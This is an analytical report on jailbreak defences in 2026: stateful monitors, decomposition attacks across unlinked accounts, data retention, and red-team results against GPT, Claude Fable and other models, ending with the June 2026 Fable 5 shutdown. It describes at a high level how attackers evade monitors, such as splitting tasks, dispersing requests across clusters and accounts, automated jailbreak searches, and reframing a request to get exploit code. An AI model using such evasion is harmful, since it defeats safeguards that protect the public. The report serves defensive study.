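Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a stateful monitor for language models. They wanted to catch people who split a cyberattack into innocent-looking tasks and give them to AI agents through separate accounts. Their monitor works in four steps:

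1. An ordinary single-interaction monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents the meaning, and multiplies this list with the centre of each existing cluster of requests to measure how similar they are. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious earlier requests, without duplicates. The system adds up the highest scores and checks whether the total passes a threshold.
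4. If it does, or if the current request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to allow the new one.

Several mildly suspicious requests can together trigger a review that none would have triggered alone. The system compares each request with cluster centres instead of every past conversation, so it adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

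Brown and colleagues hid attacks among harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for the best ordinary monitor at the same false-positive rate of 1.47%. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the stateful monitor caught between 81% and 87% at false-positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%, while the ordinary monitor caught 75% at a rate of 2.7%.

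These gains are modest, and the false-positive rate is high for everyday use. A rate of 1.47% means about 400 refusals in 27,200 harmless conversations. Harmful conversations probably make up far less than 1% of conversations on a commercial service, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew. A monitor like this might work better for choosing which accounts to review than for refusing requests automatically.

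The more relevant result for BPJ came from red-teaming. Six people with full knowledge of how the monitor worked attacked successive versions of it for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts through 1,159 user identities. Brown and colleagues were surprised to find that the monitor also helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks. People developing a jailbreak reuse variants of it, even when they switch accounts, and the monitor could analyse those variants together. An automated search also has to send many related requests, so it may leave a similar pattern, but the published experiments did not include BPJ.

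The red-teamers also found that they could get related requests into separate clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous requests stayed in the system's memory too long and caused false positives. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems, but concluded that a determined attacker could still hide evidence. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also found that splitting up a harmful task often defeated a stateful monitor.

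### When accounts cannot be linked

Better software can only partly solve the problem of multiple accounts. Three accounts might each ask a harmless-looking question, with answers that together would complete a dangerous task. The accounts may belong to three strangers, or to one person who will combine the answers somewhere else. If the company sees the same traffic in both cases, it cannot tell them apart by analysing that traffic.

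Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved this observation mathematically in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They imagined an ideal defender with unlimited computing power, a complete history of requests and perfect knowledge of what each answer could contribute to a harmful task. Its success depends on how honest users behave. The defender can treat new accounts more strictly if honest people who ask sensitive questions return through recognisable accounts while attackers arrive through new ones. But if those honest people also arrive through new accounts, any extra blocking affects them too. If attackers can retry and learn from what the system allows, the defender loses its advantage even in the first case.

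They then tested ten defences on 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. A defence could block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too much. The ten included versions of Brown and colleagues' approach and of *TwinGate* (2026), a system designed for traffic that a company cannot trace to particular accounts. *TwinGate* had outperformed three other defences in its own tests, so its poor result here is probably due more to the harder conditions than to bad design.

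BPJ is in one respect easier to spot than a split-up task, because its search keeps triggering the classifier, whereas each piece of a split-up task is something the company would normally allow. But both are hard to detect when the requests are spread across accounts. A company that cannot link 11,000 accounts sees 11,000 small counts of flagged requests instead of one very large count, and some of the small ones may resemble those of a biologist doing legitimate work.

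Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers. If each new account cost an attacker even $5, 11,000 accounts would cost $55,000, compared with $330 for the search itself. But the same checks exclude some legitimate users and require others to give up their anonymity.

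### Detection in time or in hindsight

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, September 2026) makes the same recommendation as AISI for a different threat, the distillation attack. In this attack, a rival developer collects large numbers of answers from a company's model and trains its own model on them. The paper found that defences applied to individual answers, such as showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning, could fail once the attacker trained its model further. Like a BPJ search, a distillation attack involves many requests that a company might recognise more easily as a group.

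Javaheri and colleagues therefore call for batch-level defences, and name BPJ as another attack that these might stop. But they judge that existing batch-level defences probably detect attacks only in hindsight. They say real-time detection is difficult, partly because attackers reportedly use many accounts in different places. They based this judgement on public reports, so a company could have a better system that it has not described. The paper is not a fully independent endorsement of AISI's advice, since Yarin Gal is an author of both and the acknowledgements thank two AISI staff for help getting computing power.

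Reviewing past requests helps more against some attacks than others. A company cannot take back answers that a rival has already copied, or weapon-making instructions that someone has saved. It has a better chance of preventing harm from BPJ, because the attacker has to search for a jailbreak before getting useful answers. AISI gives a two-day window for its tests of GPT-5's classifier, so a review every few hours might interrupt a similar search, while a monthly review would come too late. If the company had kept the requests, it could still find the finished jailbreak text in a late review and block it for everyone else.

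Delaying a ban also has an advantage, because BPJ depends on the classifier's immediate verdicts. A ban that arrives hours later, after thousands of requests, reveals much less about what triggered it. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, attackers who learned from immediate decisions to allow or block their requests succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for those who stuck to a fixed approach.

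### The cost of keeping people's requests

A developer can compare today's request with earlier ones only if it has stored them. Many businesses pay for AI on the condition that the developer does not store their requests, an arrangement called zero data retention. This matters to banks, hospitals and law firms, which may have promised their own clients that nobody else will hold their information.

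The defences also have a gap when customers use zero data retention. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, this keeps customers' content out of the logs the company uses to monitor abuse. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* that its existing safety systems for these customers judged each interaction individually.

Anthropic first responded by requiring data retention for its most capable models, which included Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. From 9 June 2026, it kept requests and answers for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. The change did not affect consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their data. Anthropic explained that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as a jailbreaking method that tries hundreds of slight variations of one prompt.

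Anthropic tried to limit the loss of privacy. Its employees could read a conversation only if the system had flagged it for potentially serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers used software that prevented copying and recorded every access in a log they could not alter. The system deleted the data after 30 days unless it was needed for a safety investigation or a legal requirement.

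This was not enough for many companies. On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* said that customers generally understood the reason for retention, but many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required it. Anthropic replaced the requirement with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software examines the traffic over a rolling period and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described the change as a retreat after pushback from customers.

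OpenAI had announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, two weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. The customer either stores the content or holds the only keys to it. Software looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a short signal giving the type and severity of any problem. OpenAI can use it to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff cannot read the content unless the customer shares it.

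Both designs seem well suited to a bank that wants to know whether a thief is using one of its passwords. Anthropic says it has seen misuse of this kind, which is hard to detect without monitoring. The designs are less obviously suited to a customer that is itself the attacker, particularly if Anthropic relies on that customer's staff to investigate. Neither announcement explains whether the software can compare requests from different customers, which it would need to do to recognise one search spread across several organisations.

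### Announced measures and tested ones

The companies have published much more about the design of these systems than about how well they work:

| Measure | Status | Detection results in the company's account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's measures against BPJ | Developed by February 2026, according to AISI | None |
| OpenAI's account enforcement | In use with GPT-5.6 in July 2026 | None |
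| Anthropic's 30-day retention | In force from June 2026, with exemptions from September | None |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | In testing with early customers in August 2026 | None |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Announced in September 2026 for a phased release | None |

Some of these measures have since become available. OpenAI's developer documentation now lists zero retention with Private Safety Processing among its options. Anthropic still described its own system as a phased release beginning in the autumn, but on 23 November *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that business customers could now keep requests and answers on their own servers. To judge how well such a system works against BPJ, outsiders would still need to know how many requests an attacker could send before the company noticed,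 and how many innocent accounts the company would stop in the process.

In September, Anthropic said that effective detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time". In the same announcement, it gave eligible customers zero data retention on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready. The exemptions may have been a reasonable risk with established businesses, since Anthropic knows who they are. But Anthropic accepted, for some traffic, the limitation that the June policy was meant to remove.

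### Why better classifiers still help

Batch-level monitoring and classifiers depend on each other. A monitor that counts flags needs a classifier to produce them. The classifier can also stop a harmful answer before anyone reads it, while a review of the account may come hours later.

A stronger classifier also makes the attacker's search longer, which gives the monitor more to find. BPJ's search took at most 30,000 requests against AISI's simple classifier and 660,000 against Anthropic's. If each classifier flagged half of the requests and the company banned accounts after 30 flags, the attacker would need 500 accounts for the simple classifier and 11,000 for Anthropic's. At $5 an account, the cost would rise from $2,500 to $55,000. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* similarly says that some defences applied to single exchanges may increase the time and complexity of a successful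 attack.

Reducing false positives also helps, because each flag is then stronger evidence against the person who triggered it. If the rate in the earlier example fell from 0.05% to 0.025%, the company could ban ordinary accounts after eight flags instead of ten and still make fewer wrongful bans, about one in every 16 million accounts.

AISI recommends layers of defence so that no single failure defeats the whole system, and its researchers compare this with standard practice in cyber security. Defenders there combine live checks with later analysis, draw on several sources of data, and accept that some individual attacks will get through. The layers have to fail for different reasons, because having several adds little if one trick defeats them all. OpenAI says it trains GPT-5.6's refusals separately from its classifiers and later checks so that their mistakes are less likely to coincide.

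## Tests of later models, April to September 2026

After February, OpenAI and Anthropic added stronger safeguards to their new models and let outsiders attack them before release. AISI kept finding jailbreaks, often within hours, while most other testers found few or none. Differences in the testers' skill, in what they could see and in what they counted as success explain much of this gap.

Most of the tests concerned hacking rather than biology. A single answer to a biology question can be enough to cause harm, but in a cyberattack the model can work as an agent, running a command, reading the result and deciding what to try next, perhaps hundreds of times. The jailbreak has to keep working throughout. If each step had an independent 98% chance of getting past the safeguards, an attack of 100 steps would succeed about 13% of the time. Real steps are not independent, but a jailbreak that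 works on single questions can still fail well before the end of an attack.

### GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got forbidden content from the model on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model was working as an agent over several exchanges.

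OpenAI does not say how many requests it supplied, what method AISI used or how much AISI knew about the safeguards. An outsider without AISI's experience might need much longer than six hours.

OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. AISI could not verify that they worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. Other outside testers had also attacked the cyber safeguards, and OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak from these testers that the company had verified. OpenAI describes their work separately from AISI's, so this claim may not cover AISI's jailbreak. Even if it does, blocking a known jailbreak is easier than preventing new ones, and an attacker who found one in six hours could look for another.

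The biology safeguards held up better. Experts who kept trying could get the model itself to give forbidden answers, but OpenAI says its reasoning monitor identified the serious cases.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards on hacking and biology. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a cyber defence that combines a probe with a separate classifier, as Constitutional Classifiers++ does. When this defence blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it on most of Anthropic's products.

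The safeguards often acted partway through a task. The ExploitBench benchmark tests whether a model can exploit flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On the benchmark, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Within a few hours, AISI had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about subjects such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two more days, AISI had extended it to agent tasks, where it sometimes got the model through several malicious steps but could not reliably get it through a complete long task. The safeguards therefore fell short of Anthropic's expectation if answers to single questions count as a failure, but they were still holding when Anthropic published the results if only complete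 attacks count.

AISI said these were interim results from a compressed testing window, and that it had needed to adapt its methods substantially for long agent tasks. It warned that the time taken did not measure the relative strength of Fable 5's safeguards and was not directly comparable with its other tests. The times of "a few hours" for Fable 5 and six hours for GPT-5.5 therefore do not show that OpenAI's safeguards were stronger. AISI was still testing Fable 5 when it was released.

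Anthropic also hired outside companies and ran a bug bounty with Gray Swan. Many of these testers attacked Opus 4.8 with a close copy of Fable 5's safeguards, rather than Fable 5 itself:

| Tester | Main target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
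| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier jailbreak, and about five days on BPJ | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak with BPJ |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on ransomware | None |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
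| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No compliance with harmful single questions |

The public bounty has the most impressive numbers. Both successful jailbreaks were for simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses, and participants had to reframe the question or build extra software around the model to suit the task. But participants worked through Gray Swan's website without direct programming access to the model, so they could not run highly automated attacks. They also could not return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. The bounty is good evidence about manual attacks, but it gives little idea of how the safeguards would withstand a search like BPJ's, which sent 660,000 requests to Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

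The private bounty adds very little evidence about Fable 5's safeguards, although its participants attacked Fable 5 itself. At the public bounty's success rate, 2,000 attempts would produce 0.04 jailbreaks on average, so zero was by far the most likely result even if the safeguards were somewhat stronger or weaker. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks on participants and the programme's short duration kept the number of attempts low.

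The choice of jailbreaks may explain why the unnamed partner's result looks inconsistent with that of AISI, which got answers to single questions within hours. The partner tried 30 jailbreaks that were already public, while AISI's team developed its own. A company can test its safeguards against every published jailbreak before release, so it is most likely to block those.

Anthropic's own comparison is better controlled. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training and had it try to get several models to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker could use up to 400 turns, backtrack when blocked and split the work into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, each with its usual safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. The attacker and tasks were the same each time, so most of the drop probably came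 from the new safeguards. However, the comparison tested them against only one attacker, and Anthropic had used its own automated attackers to improve the classifiers.

### Trajectory Labs' attempt to use BPJ

Trajectory Labs, one of the companies Anthropic hired, spent roughly five days trying to apply BPJ to these safeguards. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on agent tasks, but found no universal jailbreak.

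AISI's February results left open whether BPJ can beat a defence that combines a probe with a classifier. Trajectory Labs' failure is some evidence that the newer design is harder to beat. However, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce BPJ, even with AISI's help. Five days may not have been enough for Trajectory Labs to build a version that worked as well as AISI's, and Anthropic does not say whether AISI helped.

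Anthropic also doesn't say how many requests Trajectory Labs sent. A search that stopped after 50,000 requests would be weak evidence, since AISI's search against the older classifiers needed 13 times as many. Trajectory Labs wanted the model to complete hacking tasks, whereas AISI had tested whether BPJ could get answers to biology questions. BPJ partly succeeded on single questions, which suggests that the agent tasks were at least part of the difficulty.

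Trajectory Labs did better with another jailbreak, which used custom software and repeated attempts. This jailbreak got Opus 4.8 to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser despite the Fable safeguards. Trajectory Labs had developed it on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Updating the safeguards therefore delayed a skilled attacker by five days, which is useful if Anthropic can update them again before the attacker has finished adapting.

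### GPT-5.6

By July, OpenAI was running its own large automated search for universal jailbreaks. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU, or about 80 years, for the search. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost just over $1 million.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of reproducing known vulnerabilities in open-source software. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, completed 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it when the safeguards were not blocking anything, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak completed 10% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that fell to zero.

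The drop to zero shows that OpenAI could stop an attack it had already studied. AISI also tested the safeguards against attacks OpenAI had not seen. Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long agent tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to leave its hacking abilities intact.

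By the release on 9 July, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI had reported. AISI expected further testing to find similar ones, which is reasonable, since it had still found weaknesses after each earlier round of fixes.

Unlike a real attacker, AISI could read the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the classifiers' labels as they appeared. The hours it took are therefore a poor estimate of the time an outsider would need. Four private companies had similar access to the monitor's reasoning and labels, and tested the system for more than a month. OpenAI says that before launch it fixed everything the companies found.

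Somewhat surprisingly, AISI's team found in hours what a search using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours apparently did not. The results are not fully comparable, because OpenAI gives no CyberGym score for AISI's jailbreaks with the safeguards on. But they suggest that a large computing budget does not yet replace people who know where to look. They also mean that the 700,000 GPU hours should not count as time spent resisting attack, as hours of human red-teaming sometimes do.

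The cyber monitor also missed more than the biology monitor, catching 80.6% of the dangerous content in OpenAI's deliberately difficult examples, compared with 94.8% for biology. Because the set of examples was fixed, these figures do not predict how often a jailbreak would work, but they are consistent with AISI's success against the cyber safeguards.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Each company had so far tested its own models under its own conditions, which made it hard to tell whose safeguards were stronger. FAR.AI, which had earlier tested GPT-5, tried the same attacks on four leading models and published the results on 29 July in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

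FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into components and used software to recombine them. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast episode with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, this produced about 1,500 attacks. Some were random combinations, while an expert steered others towards techniques that seemed likely to work. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts in total. It called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

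For each model, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. Suppose that testing one attack costs $5. If one attack in 20 is universal, the attacker can expect to spend about $100 to find one. If none of 1,500 attacks is universal, the attacker has spent $7,500 and found nothing, so the tester can give only a minimum cost. These figures are invented, but FAR.AI's results had the same form:

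| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | $58 across every domain, or $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found, probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found, probably more than $14,000 |

The two weaker models had hundreds of universal jailbreaks between them. Some used components that a person could find online in about 15 minutes. FAR.AI expected a skilled attacker to do better than its main figures suggest. Expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

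FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 is compatible with AISI's. FAR.AI tried a prepared set of attacks, and Gleave said FAR.AI had excluded adaptive ones, in which the attacker revises a refused attack and tries again. AISI's specialists could adapt their attacks and see why an attempt had failed. GPT-5.6 therefore seems well protected against someone who collects jailbreaks from the internet, but much less so against a skilled team with inside information.

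BPJ is also adaptive, so FAR.AI's test excluded attacks like it. AISI's searches against older classifiers had cost only a few hundred dollars each, not counting research, which shows how much the price depends on the attacker's tools. As FAR.AI notes, the $14,000 estimate applies to attackers using its software. Another method might cost much more or much less.

FAR.AI's previous work with a company could also have affected the ranking. FAR.AI had attacked OpenAI's safeguards before, and OpenAI may have used what it learned to block similar attacks. That would be a real improvement, but it might make GPT-5.6 look stronger against FAR.AI's attacks than against other attackers'. FAR.AI held back some attacks from the published test, which should make it harder for companies to prepare only for the ones they know.

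Such effects can't easily explain a gap this large between developers. The gap also matches Barton-Cooper and Gleave's finding that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Gleave was involved in both pieces of work and four models are a small sample, but companies that collect jailbreaks would plausibly be better at blocking them.

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the ranking. The standard lists attacks that a leading model should withstand. FAR.AI based it entirely on defences that some developers already use, so a developer whose model fails cannot easily argue that better protection is impossible. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test more closely.

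Passing the standard proves much less than failing it, because by design a model could pass and still be vulnerable to an expert or an adaptive search. The standard is most useful for models with the weakest safeguards, which matter because an attacker who fails on one model can try another. If one widely available model can be made to give dangerous help for $58, the public gains very little protection from a competitor that costs $14,000 to jailbreak for the same help.

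### Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Both companies reported that outside testers had found no serious universal jailbreak.

Trajectory Labs returned to attack Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. It sent more than 6,500 requests but found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible successes, one of which Anthropic judged to be legitimate work on fixing a vulnerability. In the other ten, the testers had asked only for pieces of work that Anthropic's policy allows, without revealing what the work was for. Four of these ten led to a working exploit, each time with help from a weaker model.

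Those four cases resemble the split-up tasks that had defeated other defences, because no individual request broke the rules. Anthropic expects weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1. If so, the safeguards had not failed in a way that mattered, but Anthropic reports no comparison with the weaker model working alone.

Two other companies also had little success. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 100 harmful questions and 100 whose answers could be used for good or harm. It got useful information on two, both from the second group. In a separate set of 24 tasks, it got Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities but not to produce a working exploit.

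Anthropic had meanwhile changed its rules to let all Fable 5.1 users look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Some answers that would have counted as failures for Fable 5 were therefore acceptable for Fable 5.1. On Anthropic's own automated test, the two models were about equally hard to attack.

With Astra, OpenAI put more effort into the model's own refusals. In tests with jailbreaks written by other AI models, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On the high-risk biology set, the figures were 97.3% and 5.8%. OpenAI ran these tests without classifiers or monitoring.

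The biology comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI had instructed the attacking models to find prompts that worked on its GPT models, so older models were bound to do badly. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise particular attacks. It also ran a separate test in which attackers could adapt over several exchanges, and Astra again did better than earlier models.

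AISI had needed a separate, human-found jailbreak to get past the models' refusals when it used BPJ. If stronger refusals make such jailbreaks hard to find, an attacker using BPJ will have a second difficult problem to solve.

OpenAI also repeated its automated search on the complete system. Known cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, and neither did systematic variations of established attacks. However, the search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got the system to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. OpenAI put one part of this work at 200,000 GPU hours. This figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, so it does not show that OpenAI searched less than it had for GPT-5.6.

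Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to do the tasks. The testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. OpenAI does not say how long they worked, so the result is hard to compare with the month of testing before GPT-5.6.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether Astra's safeguards refused the right biology requests. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through roughly halved. They also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

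OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. It gave them the safeguards it had designed for GPT-5.6 and reported refusal rates of 79.8% for Sol and 87.5% for Luna on the cyber jailbreak test. Luna's higher score may partly reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests. Readers can therefore infer little about the other models in a family from the flagship's result.

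The accounts of jailbreak testing for Fable 5.1 and Astra include no result from AISI, the tester that had done best against their predecessors. AISI lost access to new American models for 17 days in September, but neither company links this to the missing result. The Cabinet Office said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation by 12 October. Without a comparable AISI result, it is hard to know whether these systems are much harder to jailbreak or have just not faced as strong an attacker.

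### Whether BPJ made jailbreaks easier to find

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has argued that BPJ changed the balance between attackers and defenders. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) appeared on 26 June, while Fable 5 was offline over a jailbreak reported by Amazon researchers. In it, Ben Hayum wrote that BPJ "ushered in a new era of easier jailbreak discovery", citing AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and its rapid progress against Fable 5.

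Neither OpenAI nor CNAS says that AISI used BPJ on GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes six hours of "expert red-teaming" and names no method. For Fable 5, AISI says it combined manual and automated methods with the help of cybersecurity experts, but it does not name BPJ. AISI may well have used BPJ, its own invention, but the fact that these results came after February is not evidence that it did.

The claim also depends on jailbreaks having been harder to find earlier. For that earlier period, Hayum uses January 2026, when Anthropic reported that about 1,700 hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak of Constitutional Classifiers++. But that test involved different attackers, a different company's model and mostly a different subject from AISI's test of GPT-5.5. AISI had also been finding universal jailbreaks quickly well before BPJ. By December 2025 it had found vulnerabilities in every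 system it tested, and the slower of the two biological jailbreaks it compared that year took just over seven hours. The six hours spent on a cyber jailbreak in April 2026 is not clearly faster than that.

In the published tests of the best-defended models, Trajectory Labs failed with BPJ itself and most of the other companies found no universal jailbreak. If BPJ had made jailbreaks easier for attackers in general, outside testers should have started finding more of them. This evidence is limited because AISI withheld important details and some testers lacked the access needed to run an automated search. Still, it suggests that any such change had not yet reached people outside AISI and the leading companies.

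Universal jailbreaks probably did become easier to find for a team that has a working version of BPJ and accounts the company will not ban. To show a wider change, someone would have to attack the same safeguards with and without BPJ, using attackers of similar skill.

CNAS also argues that defenders facing such attacks often have to block harmless requests to stay safe. Several releases fit this description. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards cautious, and OpenAI warned that GPT-5.6's stricter cyber safeguards could cause friction for ordinary users. But Fable 5.1 blocked far less defensive coding work than Fable 5 while remaining about as hard for Anthropic's automated attacker to break, partly because Anthropic permitted more and partly because the classifier made fewer mistakes. A company can therefore later allow some of the harmless requests it blocked when it first tightened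 its safeguards.

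## Judging how serious a jailbreak is, and the government response of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic took the model offline worldwide for almost three weeks. Researchers at Amazon, not AISI, had found the jailbreak, and it was not BPJ. Some early coverage linked the jailbreak to AISI because AISI had described its own progress against Fable 5 that week. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a belief that AISI's work had led to the order, but added that The Wall Street Journal had traced the order to Amazon.

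The dispute that followed was mostly about how serious the jailbreak was, and the AI industry had no agreed way to judge that.

### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards that keep Mythos 5's hacking abilities from Fable 5's ordinary users, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its reason for testing the model is unclear. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

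On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", an export control order addressed to a single company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to the Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered customers abroad, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that repeatedly sent Fable 5 a greeting. The replies stopped at 9:59 p.m. Washington time, just over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

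The two sides' accounts of that day conflict mainly over how much the government explained. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused, and the administration then issued the order "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had called at 1 p.m. and given the company 90 minutes to remove both models, without explaining the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order, whose text would have helped outsiders check the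 accounts.

### What the bypass produced

The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic sent her the researchers' report and asked for her opinion. She said Anthropic was not paying her and that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave Fable 5 and two other Claude models open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but repaired it when the researchers asked for that instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris called this ordinary defensive work, since defenders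 need to find a flaw, fix it and check that the fix holds.

A script that checks a repair often has to trigger the original flaw, so it can also show an attacker how to exploit that flaw. Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, had mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

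The exploit code weakens Anthropic's first description of the bypass, but probably not its main argument. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit, including the small and much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing from Fable 5 that they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

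Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but not uniquely so, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The letter is good evidence of how these experts saw the model but weaker evidence about the bypass, because Moussouris said her colleagues had not yet read the report.

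### The case for acting

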